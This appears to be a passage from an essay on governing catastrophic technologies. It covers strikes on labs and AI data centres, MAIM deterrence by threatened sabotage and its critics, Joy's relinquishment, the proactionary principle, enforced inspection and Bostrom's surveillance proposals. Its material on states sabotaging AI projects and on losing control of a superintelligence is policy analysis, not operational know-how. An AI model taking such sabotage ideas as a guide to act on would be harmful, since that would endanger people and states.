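An attack on a nuclear programme can target equipment that is rare, bulky and slow to replace. A small biological laboratory has no such equipment. Its freezers and sequencers are ordinary commercial products, someone can carry the organism away in a vial, and a colleague abroad may have a copy of the method. Bombing a laboratory that holds a dangerous pathogen could also release it. In most countries, police with a warrant would achieve more than a missile strike, because they could seize the vials and notebooks and arrest the staff. A state that refuses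 to send its police is harder to deal with, and it probably owns the laboratory.

AI has developed in the opposite way from what was expected on the list. *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) still called the idea of a "facility" completely irrelevant to AI research. But companies now train the most capable models in data centres that satellites can see and that draw as much power as a city. Bradbury's remark about uranium fits these data centres better than his remark about basements. Like Osirak, they also depend on a few foreign suppliers, who provide the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. A government that feared a rival's project could try to cut off the chips, as France could have cut off Osirak's fuel.

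The comparison fails once a model exists, because a finished model is a set of files that its owner can copy to another continent in hours. Running it takes far less computing power than training it did. The people who know how it was built change employers and take that knowledge with them. Researchers also keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computing, so the smallest data centre that poses a danger gets smaller each year. A strike could interrupt a training run and destroy expensive equipment, and might delay development by a year or two, but it would do little about copies stored elsewhere.

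### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

The threat of an attack might work where an attack itself would not. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, formerly chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that gained sole control of a superintelligence could dominate all the others, and one that lost control of it could endanger them. Rival states therefore have a strong reason to sabotage any attempt to gain sole control, first by covert interference and, if that failed, by measures as severe as attacks on data centres. Since each state knows this, the threat should deter all of them from trying. The paper argued that the great powers were already in this position, and that governments should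 make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke a response. It also suggested building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would spare people living nearby, whom Leitl's comparison left out.

MAIM is a better form of Leitl's threat. States make it to other states in advance, and it succeeds only if nobody has to carry it out. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens revenge for an attack that everyone will notice, while MAIM threatens to act before the feared event, based on evidence about what a rival is doing indoors.

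Critics focused on that difference. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation questioned the nuclear analogy and worried that the policy would encourage preventive attacks. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that states could see one another's progress well enough or reliably stop it. Supporters reply that AI companies leak information, that spies are effective, and that an unrestrained race would be worse.

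A small calculation suggests that the critics have the better of this. Suppose a state would gain G from succeeding and lose C if its rivals stopped the project. If they have a chance x of both noticing the project and stopping it, the threat deters only when

x > G / (G + C)

If a government would gain nine times as much from succeeding as it would lose from being sabotaged, the chance of successful sabotage must exceed 90% to deter it. Rivals with an 80% chance of noticing the project in time and an 80% chance of then stopping it would have only a 64% chance overall. The more valuable a superintelligence seems, the more certain the sabotage has to be, and MAIM is based on the assumption that a superintelligence is worth almost everything. A government that also feared losing control of it would be easier to deter, but that fear would give it a reason to hold back even without the threat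 of sabotage.

False alarms are the other danger. Under this policy, a state that wrongly believes its rival is close must either do nothing, which weakens the threat, or attack a nuclear power over a data centre that was only training translation software. Openness would help with both problems, and Hendrycks and his co-authors favour some inspection. But if rivals trusted each other's inspectors enough for that, they could probably agree on limits directly.

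### Joy's relinquishment and its critics

Joy thought people should give up the dangerous technologies. His example was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for anyone else, made after realising that such weapons are hard to invent but easy to copy, so developing them would have armed the country's enemies. Treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed. Joy admitted that checking compliance would be hard, because the new technologies are commercial and inspectors would have to check computer networks as well as buildings. He wanted new protection for trade secrets so that companies could safely be open. He also wanted scientists to take an oath like the one doctors take, and to have the courage to report colleagues who broke it.

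The precedent is less encouraging than he suggested, since the Soviet Union had a secret programme. The American reasoning was still sound, because a country is safer if it stops inventing easily copied weapons, whether or not its enemies do the same.

Several replies treated Joy as an enemy of technology in general. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, who pointed out that people still cannot agree whether cars were good on balance, yet Joy wanted them to judge inventions in advance. This is a good argument against judging whole technologies, but people can decide that nobody should build a mirror bacterium without settling the overall value of biology.

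Kurzweil, whose book had alarmed Joy, thought the dangers were real and often defended Joy against people who called them impossible. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) asked how broadly people should relinquish technology. Kaczynski wanted to give up all of it. Kurzweil took Joy to mean entire fields, such as nanotechnology, and objected that this would drive the work underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on the expertise. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, modeled on Foresight's rule against replicators that can survive in nature. This milder version still relied on state oversight, including regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance.

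Joy had written of limiting "certain kinds of knowledge", which could be quite narrow, but he never said which kinds. Kurzweil's question was the right one, and the biologists who set the limit at creating a complete mirror organism have since answered it for their own field.

Kurzweil's confidence in defence, which he based on the record of computer viruses, is harder to share. He estimated that viruses did damage worth less than 0.1 per cent of the benefits of computers and networks, and argued that people would respond far more vigorously to replicators that could kill. But defenders beat computer viruses by studying and repairing machines that are already infected, and early losses to anything Armageddon-class would be fatal. In *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, Kurzweil (2004) described a race in which defensive technology should stay at least a step ahead, because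 he thought stopping the technologies would take a totalitarian system. He did not explain why defence would win that race, given that an attacker with some weapons would need to succeed only once.

### More and the burden of proof

Max More was much ruder about Joy. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, he called relinquishment a fantasy worthy of "the most blinkered hippies of the '60s", and said that coercion would turn it into a "frightening dystopia". He asked how governments that had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect, would stop every company and hidden group from working on technologies that promise enormous benefits. He overstated the nuclear failure, but the rest of his argument is Bradbury's argument about basements with the profit motive added, and it counts against Leitl at least as much as against Joy. More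 was willing to accept Kurzweil's fine-grained version of relinquishment.

He and others later set out a general rule in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), which came out of a 2004 online meeting of the Extropy Institute and was a response to the precautionary principle. Under this rule, whoever wants to restrict a technology bears the burden of proof and should count the benefits that people would lose. Restrictions are worth considering only if the possible harm is severe and has a "significant probability", and they should be in proportion to it. Decision-makers should give known threats precedence over hypothetical ones and set a date for reviewing each restriction.

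Leitl's warheads fail nearly every part of this test. The requirement to revisit decisions is a good one, which his temporary cull lacked and the American funding pauses would have benefited from. But the rule is poorly suited to Armageddon-class threats. They are all hypothetical until they happen, and a strict reader might not consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction significant. The principle also gives irreversible harms priority over temporary ones and immediate threats priority over distant ones, but offers no way to choose when these priorities conflict, as they would for a replicator thirty years away.

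More (2006) also doubted that regulation would prevent the worst cases, because terrorists will not submit their devices to the authorities for approval. He is right about that, but the objection is weaker than it looks because regulators can also control the supplies. The geneticist George Church had proposed that machines for making DNA should carry electronic locators, refuse to produce the sequences of dangerous pathogens, and be sold only to approved laboratories. Such a system would hinder terrorists even if they never sought approval, although it would not stop someone who built their own machine.

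### Regulation with force behind it

Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, agreed with Joy about the danger but not the remedy. He thought countries would not give up technologies with so many peaceful uses, and would need research to defend against natural epidemics as well as weapons. He wanted international agencies that could inspect laboratories everywhere, with penalties for refusal ranging from economic sanctions to military force. The system would include Church's registered machines, Freitas's satellites and the World Health Organization's network for spotting epidemics. He also proposed taxing companies that profit from risky technologies to pay for safer designs.

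Hughes acknowledged several obstacles. Inspectors can be fooled, small laboratories are much harder to find than nuclear plants, and governments protect their own secrets. In 2001 the United States blocked inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention by rejecting a proposed protocol. (Hughes wrote that it withdrew from the convention, but it remains a member.) He also noted that the United Nations could not muster the force to stop mass killing in Darfur, which makes it hard to imagine it acting against a laboratory that had not yet killed anyone. He concluded that the world had no other choice, but needing such agencies does not show that they are possible.

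Hughes's system therefore brings back force, but only after a long series of other steps and for a different purpose. Under it, a country could avoid an attack by admitting inspectors. A state that knew only that its research frightened others would have good reason to keep them out, as Iraq and Iran did. Even Kurzweil and Joy agreed on one rule of this kind in 2005, when they jointly condemned the online publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome and called for international agreements to limit such releases.

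### Bostrom's surveillance

Regulators who watch laboratories would miss a weapon that anyone could make at home. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considered four ways to protect civilization from such a technology, which Bostrom called a "black ball": restricting technological development, reducing the number of people who would misuse the technology, policing everyone very effectively, and governing the world as a whole. Bostrom thought a general halt to technology was neither feasible nor desirable, but he favoured slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

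Bostrom doubted that changing people's motives would be enough alone, and a simple calculation supports him. If 1,000 people each had a 1% chance of carrying out a devastating attack in a given year, at least one attack would be almost certain. If persuasion won over 900 of them, the chance would still be 63%. Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, answered Bostrom with two proposals that he considered modest. He suggested mapping the possible paths of technology in advance, so that people know which ones lead to dangerous inventions, and deradicalising would-be destroyers to reduce their number. Both would be worth trying, but a map of dangerous inventions would also help anyone looking for one, and persuasion would have to win over 999 of the 1,000 people in this example to bring the risk down to 1% a year.

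Preventive policing would have to be thorough. Bostrom illustrated it with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would monitor the recordings and alert an officer when someone seemed to be assembling a weapon. He calculated that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the system could cover the world for less than 1% of world GDP. Every country would have to take part, because any that refused would become the obvious place to build a weapon, so this kind of policing would lead to world government.

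Bostrom argued that a vulnerable world would give people some reason to want these measures, but acknowledged that the reasons against them might be stronger. A government that could detect anyone building a bomb at home could also detect every meeting of its opponents. If it became a tyranny, nobody could organise against it and no free country would remain outside it, which might amount to an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's own definition. He considered building the system in advance and switching it on only after a black ball appeared. That would shorten the period of surveillance, but the complete system would already exist, and a leader could activate it by claiming that a black ball had appeared.
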